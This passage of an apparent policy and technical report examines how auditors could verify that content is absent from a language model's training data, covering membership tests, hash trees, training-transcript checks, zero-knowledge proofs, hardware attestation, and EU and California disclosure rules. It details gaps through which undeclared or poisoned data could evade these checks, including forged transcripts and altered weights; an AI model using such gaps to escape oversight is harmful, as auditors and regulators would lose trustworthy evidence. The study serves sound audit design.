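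Shetty and colleagues' figures suggest that this can happen. The table shows the results for the model trained on all eight datasets.

| Dataset | Documents | ρ with reference | ρ with distilled reference | Δ | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 500 | 0.328 | 0.590 | −0.262 | 1.000 |
| Freelaw | 990 | 0.411 | 0.490 | −0.079 | 0.982 |
| Reddit | 650 | 0.449 | 0.488 | −0.039 | 0.817 |
| Hacker News | 500 | 0.404 | 0.384 | +0.020 | 0.354 |
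| Common Crawl | 500 | 0.512 | 0.488 | +0.024 | 0.302 |
| Ubuntu chats | 688 | 0.312 | 0.259 | +0.053 | 0.162 |
| arXiv | 500 | 0.447 | 0.393 | +0.054 | 0.113 |
| Enron | 359 | 0.432 | 0.355 | +0.077 | 0.128 |

In five of the eight cases, Δ is positive, the direction that counts as evidence of absence. The samples were too small to rule out chance, so the true differences may be zero or negative. But if the arXiv figure holds in a larger sample, PRISM would have an even chance of wrongly clearing the dataset with about 920 papers. On the same assumption, about 750 e-mails would be enough for the Enron dataset. The risk of a wrong answer would then grow with the sample size, so PRISM would not give auditors the guarantee they need.

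The choice of reference model matters even more. When Shetty and colleagues tried smaller references on the same trained model, they got these p-values:

| Reference model | PubMed | Hacker News | arXiv | Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.858 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.461 | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.0004 |
| Pythia-1b | 1.000 | 0.354 | 0.113 | 0.302 |

With the two smaller references, PRISM wrongly cleared the dataset in six of eight cases. A small model may be unable to imitate the target well, which would lower the target's correlation with the distilled reference and push Δ up. Shetty and colleagues recommend a sufficiently large reference. But these eight cases are their only tests in which the reference was smaller than a target that had trained on the data. An auditor's reference would normally be smaller than the target, because it has to be an older open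 model, while the target may be the largest model on the market. PRISM did work with a small reference and a much larger target, Pythia-6.9b, but only for data that the target had not seen.

The weight λ also affects the result. Shetty and colleagues tested several values on Wikipedia text, using Pythia-410m before and after its extra training, and chose the smallest one that reliably avoided a false clearance. They found that λ must be above 0.6. An auditor of a commercial model has no version known to have trained on the dataset, so the auditor cannot repeat this calibration or know whether 0.7 is high enough.

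The extra training was also short. In a full-scale training run, trillions of tokens may follow a dataset and weaken its effect on the ranking. The target would then rank the documents much as an untrained model does, which PRISM treats as evidence of absence.

Shetty and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM can't handle a dataset that the developer used only in part, which is a serious limitation because an imperfect filter leaves some documents behind. Suppose a filter removes 495 of 500 documents and the model trains on the other five. Even if each of the five moved 250 places in the ranking, a perfect correlation would fall by only about 0.015, while Δ for unseen data was mostly above 0.25. PRISM would almost certainly classify the dataset as unseen even though the model trained on five of its documents.

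Other pooled tests have the same weakness. If the model trained on only a share f of the suspect documents, the average effect shrinks to f times its full size, and the number of pairs needed grows by a factor of 1/f². In the OLMo 2 experiment, 80% power would take about 50 pairs if half of the suspect documents had stayed in the corpus, 1,200 if a tenth had, and 120,000 if one in a hundred had. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a method that needs only a model's text output, but it also fails when the developer used less than half of the dataset. The paper argues that such cases are no longer suitable for dataset inference.

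### Which claims these tests suit

Pooled tests work best on benchmarks, which contain hundreds of similar items that developers often copy as a single file. The creator of a new benchmark could prepare for these tests by shuffling the questions, publishing a random half and keeping the other half private. Shuffling would make the order test valid. The private half would provide a matched held-out set for dataset inference and new questions for comparing scores, as long as its owner never sends it to a developer who might train on it. A negative result would be evidence against repeated copies of the published file or a large boost to the score, but would not show that every question was absent.

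Personal data rarely comes in the quantities this kind of test needs. A telephone number is one short string, and few people appear in hundreds of similar documents. A company whose customer records had leaked could test whether a model saw the database as a whole if it had comparable records that never leaked, but a customer would learn almost nothing about their own entry from the result.

For dangerous knowledge, the tests can show at most that the developer used a filter. An auditor could sample the documents that the developer says it deleted and test whether the model trained on them as a group. If the developer had skipped the filtering, the model would have trained on all of them, which these tests can detect. The documents that a real filter missed are not in that sample, and there are too few of them for a pooled test to find.

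## Proving that the model was trained on the corpus that was checked

Even if an auditor has searched and sampled a corpus and found it clean, the developer may have also trained the model on other files. Tests on the finished model rarely settle whether this happened.

The auditor therefore needs evidence that the corpus has not changed since the check, that the training run used it, and that the run used nothing else.

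### Hash trees

A commitment is enough to fix the corpus. According to *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025), commitments are usually binding, meaning nobody can feasibly replace the data afterwards, and hiding, meaning they reveal nothing about the data.

The simplest commitment is one hash of the whole corpus, but checking it takes all the files. With a hash tree, the developer can reveal one document at a time. Take a corpus of four documents, A to D, with the hashes 42, 91, 17 and 68. (Real hashes have up to 78 digits.) The developer sorts the hashes, combines each pair of neighbours into a new hash, and repeats this until only one number, the root, is left:

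```
            53
         /      \
       35        80
      /  \      /  \
    17    42  68    91
     C     A   D     B
```

The developer publishes the root (53) and the number of documents. To prove later that D was in the corpus, the developer hands over D and the hashes 91 and 35. The auditor hashes D to get 68, combines 68 with 91 to get 80, and combines 35 with 80 to get 53. If a single character of D had changed, the result would not match the root.

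Each doubling of the corpus adds one hash to the proof. For Olmo 3's deduplicated corpus of 9.7 billion documents, a proof would take 34 hashes, or about one kilobyte. Once the developer has published the root, the auditor can also sample documents at random by their position in the tree.

Because the hashes are in order, the same tree can prove that an exact document is absent. If the document's hash is 55, the developer shows that 42 is at position two and 68 is at position three. A hash of 55 would have to be between them, but there is no position between two and three. This works only if the whole tree is sorted, since otherwise a dishonest developer could have put 55 somewhere else. Someone has to check the order once, which takes the full list of hashes but not the documents.

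The proof does not cover a reworded copy. With one extra comma, the document might have the hash 12, and the developer could truthfully prove that 55 is absent. The proof would also miss Paul's article inside a longer page, because only the whole page has a hash. The developer could instead build the tree from every run of 13 tokens. For the K2 Team's 22 trillion tokens, this would take up to 22 trillion hashes, or about 700 terabytes. That is feasible, but it would only let someone who cannot see the corpus verify the result of an exact search, which can still miss reworded copies.

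### Checking a transcript of the training run

A published root does not show that the developer trained on the documents under it. The most direct check would be to train the model again on the committed corpus and compare the results. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, consider that doing this often would take far too much computing power, since a government would need as much for its audits as all the developers together. The results would also not match exactly, because small differences in hardware behavior mean that no two runs end with the same weights (the numbers that a model learns).

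Some researchers propose less compute-intensive checks on a training transcript. The transcript contains the training data in order, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during the run.

Researchers have managed to forge transcripts for small networks under earlier schemes. Many forgeries exploit the developer's freedom to choose the starting weights and the order of the data, so Choi and colleagues take that freedom away. The developer has to compute a seed from the documents themselves,

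seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r),

where H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the documents and r is a short number that the developer may choose. A public random number generator turns the seed into the starting weights and the data order. Changing one character of one document gives a different seed, and with it different starting weights and an unrelated order. A developer who swaps a document after training would have to explain why the checkpoints fit the old order.

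The auditor can test that fit because a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. Choi and colleagues measure it as

memorisation = average loss on held-out documents − loss on this document.

In an honest transcript, memorisation of a segment's documents should jump at the checkpoint that follows the segment. This pattern appeared in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained on 8.8 billion tokens and in Pythia models with up to one billion parameters. It was clear enough to detect by testing 1% of each segment.

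The estimated computation is low because the auditor computes the loss on only four sets of documents, each about 1% of the data. Computing a loss takes about a third as much work as training on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% × 1/3 ≈ 1.3% of the computation in the original run.

These tests leave a serious gap in a claim of absence, because the auditor can measure memorisation only for documents the developer declared. To find undeclared data, the auditor has to repeat some of the training. The auditor selects the segments between checkpoints in which the weights moved unusually far, plus a few at random, and retrains each one from its starting checkpoint. If the resulting weights are further from the developer's next checkpoint than hardware differences can explain, the transcript is probably false.

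The 1.3% excludes retraining. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so each repeated segment adds about 5.6% of the original computation. If undeclared data went into a single segment that does not look unusual, the auditor's chance of picking that segment equals the share of the run being repeated.

The additions in the experiment were also large. The smallest was computer code amounting to 5% of one segment, or about 25 million tokens. A few extra documents could change the weights less than hardware noise does. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that any check that uses much less compute than full retraining will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points, and that theirs cannot yet detect copyright violations. Their check could provide good evidence that a developer did not train on a large second corpus, but it could not show that one recipe for a pathogen was absent.

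The auditor also has to receive the data, weights and code, keep them secret, and own hardware that can reproduce parts of the run. Few developers would agree to this unless the law required it.

### Training Witnesses

In September 2026, Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, presented a system that shifts most of this work to the developer. Training consists of many updates, in each of which the model processes a batch of text and adjusts its weights. A recording program runs alongside and does the following for every update:

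1. It records a short fingerprint of the weights, a fingerprint of the optimiser's state (the stored values that help determine the next adjustment), and hashes of the batch.
2. After the update, it records new fingerprints of the weights and the optimiser's state.
3. It derives a random number from everything recorded so far. In about 1% of cases, this number triggers a replay, in which the program repeats the update from the same starting point and compares the results.

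The developer learns which updates the program will replay only after the results of those updates are recorded. Each record contains a hash of the previous one and a signature made with a key that the program uses only once, so nobody can alter a record without breaking the hash chain.

Hashing billions of weights after every update would be slow, so the program hashes a smaller sketch of them as the fingerprint. To make the sketch, it multiplies each row of weights by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns. With ten columns, a row of 1,000 weights shrinks to ten numbers, and any change to the row that leaves all ten numbers the same must alter at least 11 weights. A change that escapes the sketch is therefore easier for a replay to find, because it alters more weights.

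Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In the reference run, with 2.02 billion parameters on two graphics processors, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. They measured this over 100 million tokens, a tiny part of a full training run. The system almost always detected substituted, added and removed data at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. It detected added data much better than the memorisation tests of Choi and colleagues did.

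However, the undeclared data in these tests was spread evenly over the run, so it affected many updates. If a replay always exposes a false update, the chance of catching k false updates with a 1% replay rate is

1 − 0.99ᵏ.

If the program replays a random 1% of the updates, its chance of catching at least one false update is 1% if there is one, 10% if there are ten, 63% if there are a hundred and 95% if there are 299. In Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, each update held 491,520 tokens, so ten updates would hold about as much text as fifty novels. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten false updates, the program would have to replay 26% of the run. That would still give only a 26% chance of catching a single undeclared document that appeared in one update.

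The assumption that a replay exposes every false update is reasonable for ordinary training on undeclared data, because such training changes the optimiser's state, which the replay compares in full. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker against someone who alters only a few weights to evade the sketch. Liu and Sharma rely mainly on experiments for that case. They optimised changes to a 100-million-parameter model to evade the sketch, and it still detected all the altered models they report.

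The checks an auditor can run depend on what the developer discloses. With only the record and the final weights, the auditor can check that a known text is absent. The record contains a hash of every run of tokens of a fixed length, so the auditor hashes the runs in a benchmark question and looks for those hashes in the record. This check would miss a paraphrased question, as would a search of a sorted tree. The auditor needs the training data itself to verify that the developer trained on the data it declared. Checking for dangerous biology also requires the data, because hashes don't reveal a text's topic.

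The recording program runs on the developer's own machine, so the auditor still has to trust that the developer cannot take it apart and imitate it. Liu and Sharma disguised the program's code to make this difficult. They let an AI agent based on Kimi K3 attack the system for eight hours, and it failed to produce a false record, but they have not commissioned a professional security audit. Replacing the disguise with cryptographic proofs would remove the need for this trust but make the system slower. The auditor also has to inspect the starting weights, because the system does not verify what they already contain.

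### Zero-knowledge proofs

A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince the auditor that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the computation's private inputs. In principle, the developer could prove that a stated training program, applied to a committed corpus, produced the committed weights, while keeping both the corpus and the weights secret.

To prove that the model was trained on the checked corpus, the developer translates the training program into equations between whole numbers and commits to the intermediate values. The auditor then sends random challenges that a false value would almost certainly fail. Much of training consists of multiplying matrices, which means adding up a huge number of products. A method called sumcheck verifies a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds, so 30 rounds are enough for about a billion terms. The auditor does very little work, but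 the developer must still process every term.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviewed how fast such systems had become by November 2026. The table combines its figures with one for Kaizen from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and one for zkDL from Liu and Sharma. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains on top of a fixed model. The times were measured on different hardware, so they are only roughly comparable.

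| System | What it proves | Model | Time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | One training update | 10 million parameters | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | One training update | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| VFT | One update of an adapter | Size not reported | 17–31 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One update of an adapter | 3–13 billion parameters | 2–4 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | The loss on 512 tokens | 1.1–13 billion parameters | 41–131 seconds |

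With VeriLoRA, proving an adapter update takes about a thousand times as long as performing it. At that rate, a one-month training run would need more than 80 years of proving on the same hardware, and training a whole model changes far more weights than training an adapter. Memory is another obstacle. According to Xia and colleagues, the proof for a single adapter update of a seven-billion-parameter model allocates 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, and it fits on one processor only because the program handles one layer at a time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) ranks cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms it surveys.

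Some faster systems prove less than an auditor needs to show that content is absent. In zkLLMPoT, the developer first commits to the weights, the auditor then picks some texts, and the developer proves the model's loss on them. An auditor could use this to run a membership test without seeing the weights or trusting the reported loss, but the loss would still be the same weak evidence about a single document. The timings also cover only the model's main operations. Namazi and colleagues' system aims to prove that a model learned from an authorised dataset, such as a hospital's records, but this would not rule out that the model also learned from other data.

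ZkAudit, a scheme described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), comes closer to this goal. The developer commits to the dataset and the model weights, then proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later request the result of a function they choose, such as a count of the documents containing a certain telephone number, and receive a proof that the result is correct without seeing the corpus. But the scheme first requires a full proof of training, which is not yet practical for a large model.

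### Attestation by secure hardware

A developer can avoid that overhead if the auditor trusts the chips. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read or change, and sign a statement about what ran there. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield et al., 2026) does this with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. The Intel processor hashes the software before it starts. The software hashes the data it reads, trains the model on the graphics processor, and hashes the resulting weights. The Intel processor then signs these hashes together with evidence that the graphics processor is genuine and in its secure mode.

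Large datasets do not fit in the protected memory, so the program reads documents from an ordinary disk in random order. The owner of the machine could alter a document on the disk between the hashing and the training. To prevent this, the program hashes every document as it reads it and multiplies the hashes modulo a large prime. If three documents have the hashes 3, 5 and 7, the product is 105 regardless of the order in which the program reads them. Each hash also includes the document's position in the dataset, so the product would change if someone swapped two documents.

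Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2 on a collection of books this way. Training took 425 minutes instead of 401, and there was almost no difference when the dataset was in protected memory. For fine-tuning adapters on models with up to eight billion parameters, the method added at most about 2% to the running time. These comparisons leave out any slowdown from the secure mode itself, because the baseline runs used it too. All the tests ran on one graphics processor, and the researchers leave training across thousands of them, as large developers do, to future work.

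The same hardware can attest the filtering step if the developer runs the filtering program in the protected area. One signature then links the raw corpus to the filtered one, and another links the filtered corpus to the model. The relative overhead is larger for filtering, because it needs little computation per document. Preparing a hundredth of the book collection took 379 seconds with hashing and 236 without it.

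To rely on the signature, the auditor has to trust that Intel and NVIDIA designed their chips correctly and kept their signing keys safe. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks, such as tapping the connection between processor and memory, and leave leaks through timing and similar signals to other defences. Excluding physical attacks is a large concession, since the developer under suspicion may own the building that houses the hardware. Ansari argues that governance hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces that an inspector can find.

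With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor doesn't have to trust a chip maker, only the mathematics behind the cryptography and the program that checks the proof. With either method, the auditor still has to read the statement that was signed or proved. The statement is typically that a program with one hash, given data with a second hash, produced weights with a third. The auditor still has to establish that the program does nothing unexpected, that the data is clean, and that the released model has those weights.

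Hardware attestation is more realistic than zero-knowledge proofs for large models today, and the unsolved problem is mostly scale. Zero-knowledge proofs suit smaller tasks, such as fine-tuning an adapter on confidential records.

### Undeclared starting models

All these methods describe how a model got from one set of weights to another. If the first set came from an earlier model, the new model may have inherited knowledge that is nowhere in the committed corpus.

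The seed in Choi and colleagues' protocol guards against this because it determines random starting weights that the auditor can recompute. The other methods depend on what the developer declares. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes VFT, which proves that a fine-tuned model came from a stated public model and a committed dataset. The proof does not cover the public model's earlier training. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' system, the signature for fine-tuning includes a hash of the base model, so an auditor could follow a series of signatures back to random weights if every model in the series had its training attested by its developer.

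An auditor who suspects that a model was built from a particular starting model can test this from the outside. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe such a test in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, based on the fact that memorisation fades during training. They measure the probability that the suspect model assigns to the starting model's training texts, and correlate it with the order in which the starting model was trained on them. If that order was random and the suspect model is independent, there should be no correlation, whatever the texts are about. The test therefore has a known false positive rate, which most membership tests lack. Among more than 40 models fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases.

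The test requires knowing the order in which the suspected starting model saw its training data, and few developers publish that order. A negative result also applies only to that model.

### Later stages of training

A proof of pre-training covers training only up to a checkpoint that customers never use, so the content can still be added in any later stage. Adding a small amount of dangerous material late would even be more effective, since less training remains in which the model could forget it.

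The proof therefore has to cover every training step up to the released weights. Reinforcement learning makes this difficult, because the model produces much of its own training text during the run. Choi and colleagues' protocol does not apply here, since nobody can compute a seed from data that does not exist yet. Liu and Sharma's records could in principle cover any kind of update, but their experiments included only pre-training for ordinary language models.

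Customers who can reach the model only through a website cannot compare its weights with the proof. For them, the hardware system can sign individual answers together with a hash of the model that gave them. In a test session of 50 questions, signing added 4% to 13% to the total time, depending on the model.

### Synthetic text from a model that knew the content

Synthetic text can bring removed knowledge back without any undeclared data. If a model trained on the deleted documents writes biology lessons for the corpus, every proof in this section is still valid, because the training run uses those lessons as declared. The commitment at least ensures that the lessons are in the corpus the auditor searches and samples.

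It would help to know which model generated a text, and Kuditipudi and colleagues also have a test for this. They repeat the last part of the suspected model's training, for instance the final 1%, several times with the data in a different order, and check whether the text is more likely under the original model than under the retrained versions. A few hundred tokens of text can be enough. Another version of the test needs less computation and looks for overlaps between the text and the suspected model's training data, but it requires several hundred thousand tokens. Both versions require the order of the model's training data, so outsiders could not apply them to the OpenAI model that generated many of the K2 Team's documents.

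Even a positive result would identify only the model that generated the text, not which content it had passed on. To rule out that this model had learned the removed content, the auditor would need the same proof for its training corpus, and for the corpus of every model that had generated part of that corpus.

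## What laws and courts now require developers to show

Developers have little reason to prove that content is absent from their training data unless a law or a court makes them. The European Union's AI Act and California's AB 2013, the two main laws on training data, require only a public summary of what the developer used. European data protection law puts more of the burden of proof on the developer, but only for personal data. In the United States, courts have let plaintiffs search the developer's corpus.

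### The EU's public summary

Article 53 of the AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, including an open model, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form for this summary, which covers every stage from pre-training to fine-tuning.

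| Subject | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three ranges: under a billion tokens, up to ten trillion, or more |
| Large public datasets | Name and link |
| Smaller public datasets | General description |
| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Websites the developer crawled | Names of the crawlers, dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
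| Synthetic data | Names of the models that wrote it, if they are on the market |
| Removal of illegal content | General description of the measures |

These categories are too coarse to establish that something is absent. A public dataset counts as large only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. A developer that trained on ten trillion tokens of public text could therefore leave out the name of any dataset of up to 300 billion tokens, such as C4, which has 154 billion. The list of domains omits 90% of the sites a large developer crawled, as well as everything that came through Common Crawl, which the template treats as a public dataset.

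The entry for Common Crawl could still provide some evidence of absence. If a developer named the exact crawls it used, Paul could check whether they contain his article. If they don't, any copy the developer has must have come from somewhere else.

The entry on illegal content is the only required entry about removing unwanted material. Developers may mention blocklists, keywords or classifiers, but they don't have to give thresholds, error rates or the number of documents removed. The entry also doesn't cover most benchmark questions or dangerous knowledge, because a published mathematics problem or virology paper is usually legal. Authors can reserve their rights under copyright law, but the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* notes that nobody independently verifies whether developers respected those reservations.

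The Commission's AI Office has enforced these rules since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict market access. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The office will check whether a developer has completed the summary form, but the European Commission's notice states that it won't check whether the developer used specific content.

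Many developers have not filled in even this form properly. AIAL, a research group on AI accountability in Dublin, grades the summaries on how much they disclose and how useful they are, but not on whether they are true. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to need one but have none. Small developers of open models, such as Pleias in France, received the best grades. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+.

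When enforcement began, no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, and most of those using Common Crawl did not say which version, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it used them for the model in question. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary.

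### California's AB 2013

Since 1 January 2026, AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The law covers releases back to 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the twelve required topics, which include the sources, the number of data points, and whether the datasets contain personal information or copyrighted material. Developers must also say whether they cleaned or processed the data, and why, but they don't have to show that the cleaning worked.

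The first published version of the bill required more detail. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace how industry objections changed "a description" of the datasets to "a high-level summary" and led to general ranges being allowed for their size. They also compare the first disclosures. Google published one short statement for services from Search to Gemini, saying its datasets may include copyrighted material and that some contain personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail, including some on how it processes data. OpenAI wrote that it takes steps to "reduce the amount of personal information" in its training data. An auditor can't test that claim, because deleting even one telephone number would make it true.

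AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and sets no penalties. The state would probably rely on its Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can't collect those penalties, and to sue they must show that the missing disclosure itself cost them money. A frank summary could help a copyright owner sue the developer. Shen and colleagues point out that developers may decide a vague summary is the smaller risk.

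### xAI's challenge

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California on 29 December 2025 to block its training data law. In its complaint, the company argues that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). It says that forcing it to publish them would take its property in violation of the Fifth Amendment and compel it to speak in violation of the First. It also argues that the law is too vague.

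On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. The judge found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, which a state may regulate more freely, and that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and the duty to disclose remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so the constitutional questions will remain open whichever side wins.

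At the hearing, a judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The answer matters for any future law on audits, since an auditor would need far more information than AB 2013 requires developers to disclose. California's lawyers defend AB 2013 partly by arguing that it requires only high-level descriptions. They also argue that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

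### Secrecy, cost and hidden choices

The trade-secret argument is strongest for lists of sources. xAI says that even a partial account could show rivals what data to collect, and the European Commission accepted a similar concern when it left the exact mix of sources out of its template. The argument is weaker for evidence that a filter works, because competitors would learn almost nothing about a developer's sources from a report that its filter caught 297 of 300 planted documents.

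Developers can also object to the cost of membership access, which would let a person ask whether a particular document is in the corpus. Shen and colleagues distinguish this access from summaries and found no current policy that requires it. They accept that it would be costly and might reveal how a developer builds its corpus. Computing is probably the smaller expense, since a single server was enough for Xu and colleagues' index. Handling requests from millions of people, and arguing with them about what counts as a match, could cost much more.

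Some critics think longer summaries would still leave out what matters. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that a list of contents does not explain why the developer included them or how anyone could contest that choice. For example, outsiders don't know how the companies' crawlers prioritize pages. Orr adds that documentation written afterwards makes improvised decisions look like an orderly plan.

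The evidence on filters supports much of this. The classifier threshold in *Deep Ignorance* was one such choice, and a public summary would not mention it. But a developer could explain every decision honestly and still have missed thousands of documents. Orr's kind of disclosure would help an auditor decide which documents to plant and which parts of the corpus to sample more heavily, though the auditor would still have to test the filter and read the sample.

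### Personal data and the right to erasure

Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can require an organisation to erase their personal data in certain cases, for instance if it processed the data unlawfully. The organisation normally has a month to tell the person what it has done, but it does not have to send proof. It must, however, be able to show a regulator that it complies with the GDPR's basic principles.

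A developer can search its corpus for a telephone number and delete every copy it finds, but the model may already have learned the number. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, dealt with trained models in its Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, it must meet two conditions, taking into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use:

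- The likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant.
- The likelihood that anyone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not, is also insignificant.

Under the opinion, regulators judge each case on the developer's documentation. They can look at how the developer chose and filtered its sources, and how well the model resisted attacks such as membership inference and the extraction of training text. If the documents don't show that the measures were effective, the regulator may conclude that the developer has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance. This is much closer to requiring evidence than either of the public summaries.

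The evidence for the EDPB's anonymity test concerns what people can get out of a model, not what went into it. Hayes and colleagues could not extract even the training examples that their attack ranked highest. If those examples had been personal data, this result would support a claim that the model is anonymous, even though every example was in the corpus. Meeting the test therefore does not show that a developer removed anyone's data.

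The EDPB addressed collection more directly in July 2026, in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, which were open for public consultation until 30 October. The draft suggests that developers exclude certain kinds of data before collection and use syntax-based filters afterwards, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. For sensitive data, such as health records, developers need "concrete, demonstrable safeguards" before, during and after training, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*.

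A safeguard that a developer can demonstrate may still miss a great deal, as face blurring did in CommonPool. According to the draft, developers may not know what they have collected, and a model cannot easily unlearn it. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes the draft's openness about these limits but objects that its requirements don't always take them into account. A developer that can't know everything in its corpus can honestly demonstrate, at most, a measured error rate.

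### Official expectations on dangerous knowledge

Regulators can see more than the public about how developers filter their data. The AI Act requires developers to keep technical documentation for the AI Office that describes how they selected and filtered their data and detected unsuitable sources. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice provides a form for this documentation. *Addressing GDPR's Shortcomings in AI Training Data Transparency with the AI Act* (Tech Policy Press, 2025) describes the form as mainly a tool for regulatory oversight. Meta refused to sign the code, saying it went far beyond the scope of the Act.

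The code's chapter on safety, which applies to the most capable models, lists filtering training data as one possible measure against severe risks. Safety measures should withstand attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). Evidence like the fine-tuning experiments in *Deep Ignorance* could meet this standard, but those experiments don't measure how many target documents remain in the training data. The code sets no minimum recall for a filter.

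The AI Office could ask for that figure, since it may request further information to assess whether a developer complies. Its separate power to evaluate a model is less suited to checking a corpus, because the Act mentions access through a programming interface, source code and other technical means, but not access to training data.

### Searching a corpus under a court's supervision

Plaintiffs in American copyright cases have had more direct access to training data than any summary provides. Liu's story about Paul refers to a real lawsuit, *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, in which the novelist Paul Tremblay and other authors sued over the use of their books. In 2024 the two sides agreed on a procedure for inspecting the training data. The authors' lawyers and experts could search the data at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet connection. They could take notes, but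 they could not copy the data or bring phones or cameras into the room.

In a separate case brought by *The New York Times* and other newspapers, OpenAI provided virtual machines for searching its training data, so the newspapers' evidence was stored on equipment that OpenAI controlled. The newspapers' lawyers told the court in November 2024 that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, and that OpenAI's engineers had then erased the search results on one machine. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the newspapers had requested.

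The restrictions also affect what a search can find. To search for paraphrases, an expert needs an embedding model and an index of the corpus on the secured machine. Shen and colleagues warn that an inspector without technical training might search only for exact strings.

This matters less to the plaintiffs than to someone checking for absence, because the plaintiffs need to find only enough copies to support their claim. If they find none, they haven't proved their case, but the court doesn't have to conclude that the books were absent. Confidentiality rules also prevent them from sharing the data with another author, who would have to negotiate a new inspection.

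The plaintiffs also depend on the developer to hand over the right data. A company that conceals files from a court risks serious penalties, which gives it a stronger reason to be honest than a $2,500 fine does. Still, the inspection establishes no technical link between the files on the secured computer and the finished model.

These cases weaken the trade-secret objection to audits. OpenAI let its opponents' experts search its training data without making the data public, so a developer could give an auditor similar access under similar rules. xAI's lawsuit concerns what a company must tell the public, including its competitors, but an auditor bound to secrecy would not have to tell the public anything about the sources.

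## What an auditor could reasonably demand

Even with full access to a corpus, an auditor can test only a claim that is precise enough to fail. Before the audit, the two sides should put five things in writing:

- the definition of the target content, with the matching rule and a set of borderline cases already decided
- the corpus, identified by a commitment that covers every training stage, including synthetic text and any starting model
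- the largest number of leftovers that still counts as a pass
- the confidence level, and how many hits or misses the audit allows
- who draws the sample and who labels it

The auditor should decide how to test the developer's claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, argues that auditors should set their own criteria instead of validating an approach the company has already chosen.

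The table fills in this specification for three claims about one corpus. The corpus has ten billion documents, about as many as Olmo 3's deduplicated corpus, and ten trillion tokens. The auditor draws any samples used in the three audits.

| | Benchmark | Dangerous biology | One person's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target content | 500 questions, verbatim or reworded | A topic with a written definition | Documents with any of the person's listed identifiers |
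| Largest tolerated amount | No verbatim copies, and reworded copies of fewer than 15 questions | Fewer than 10,000 documents, filter recall of at least 99% for each kind of document, and no complete instructions | None |
| Confidence | 95% for the recall of the search | 95% for each figure | Not statistical, because a program checks every document |
| Who labels | A language model, tested on planted paraphrases | A language model and biologists | The auditor's staff |

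### A benchmark

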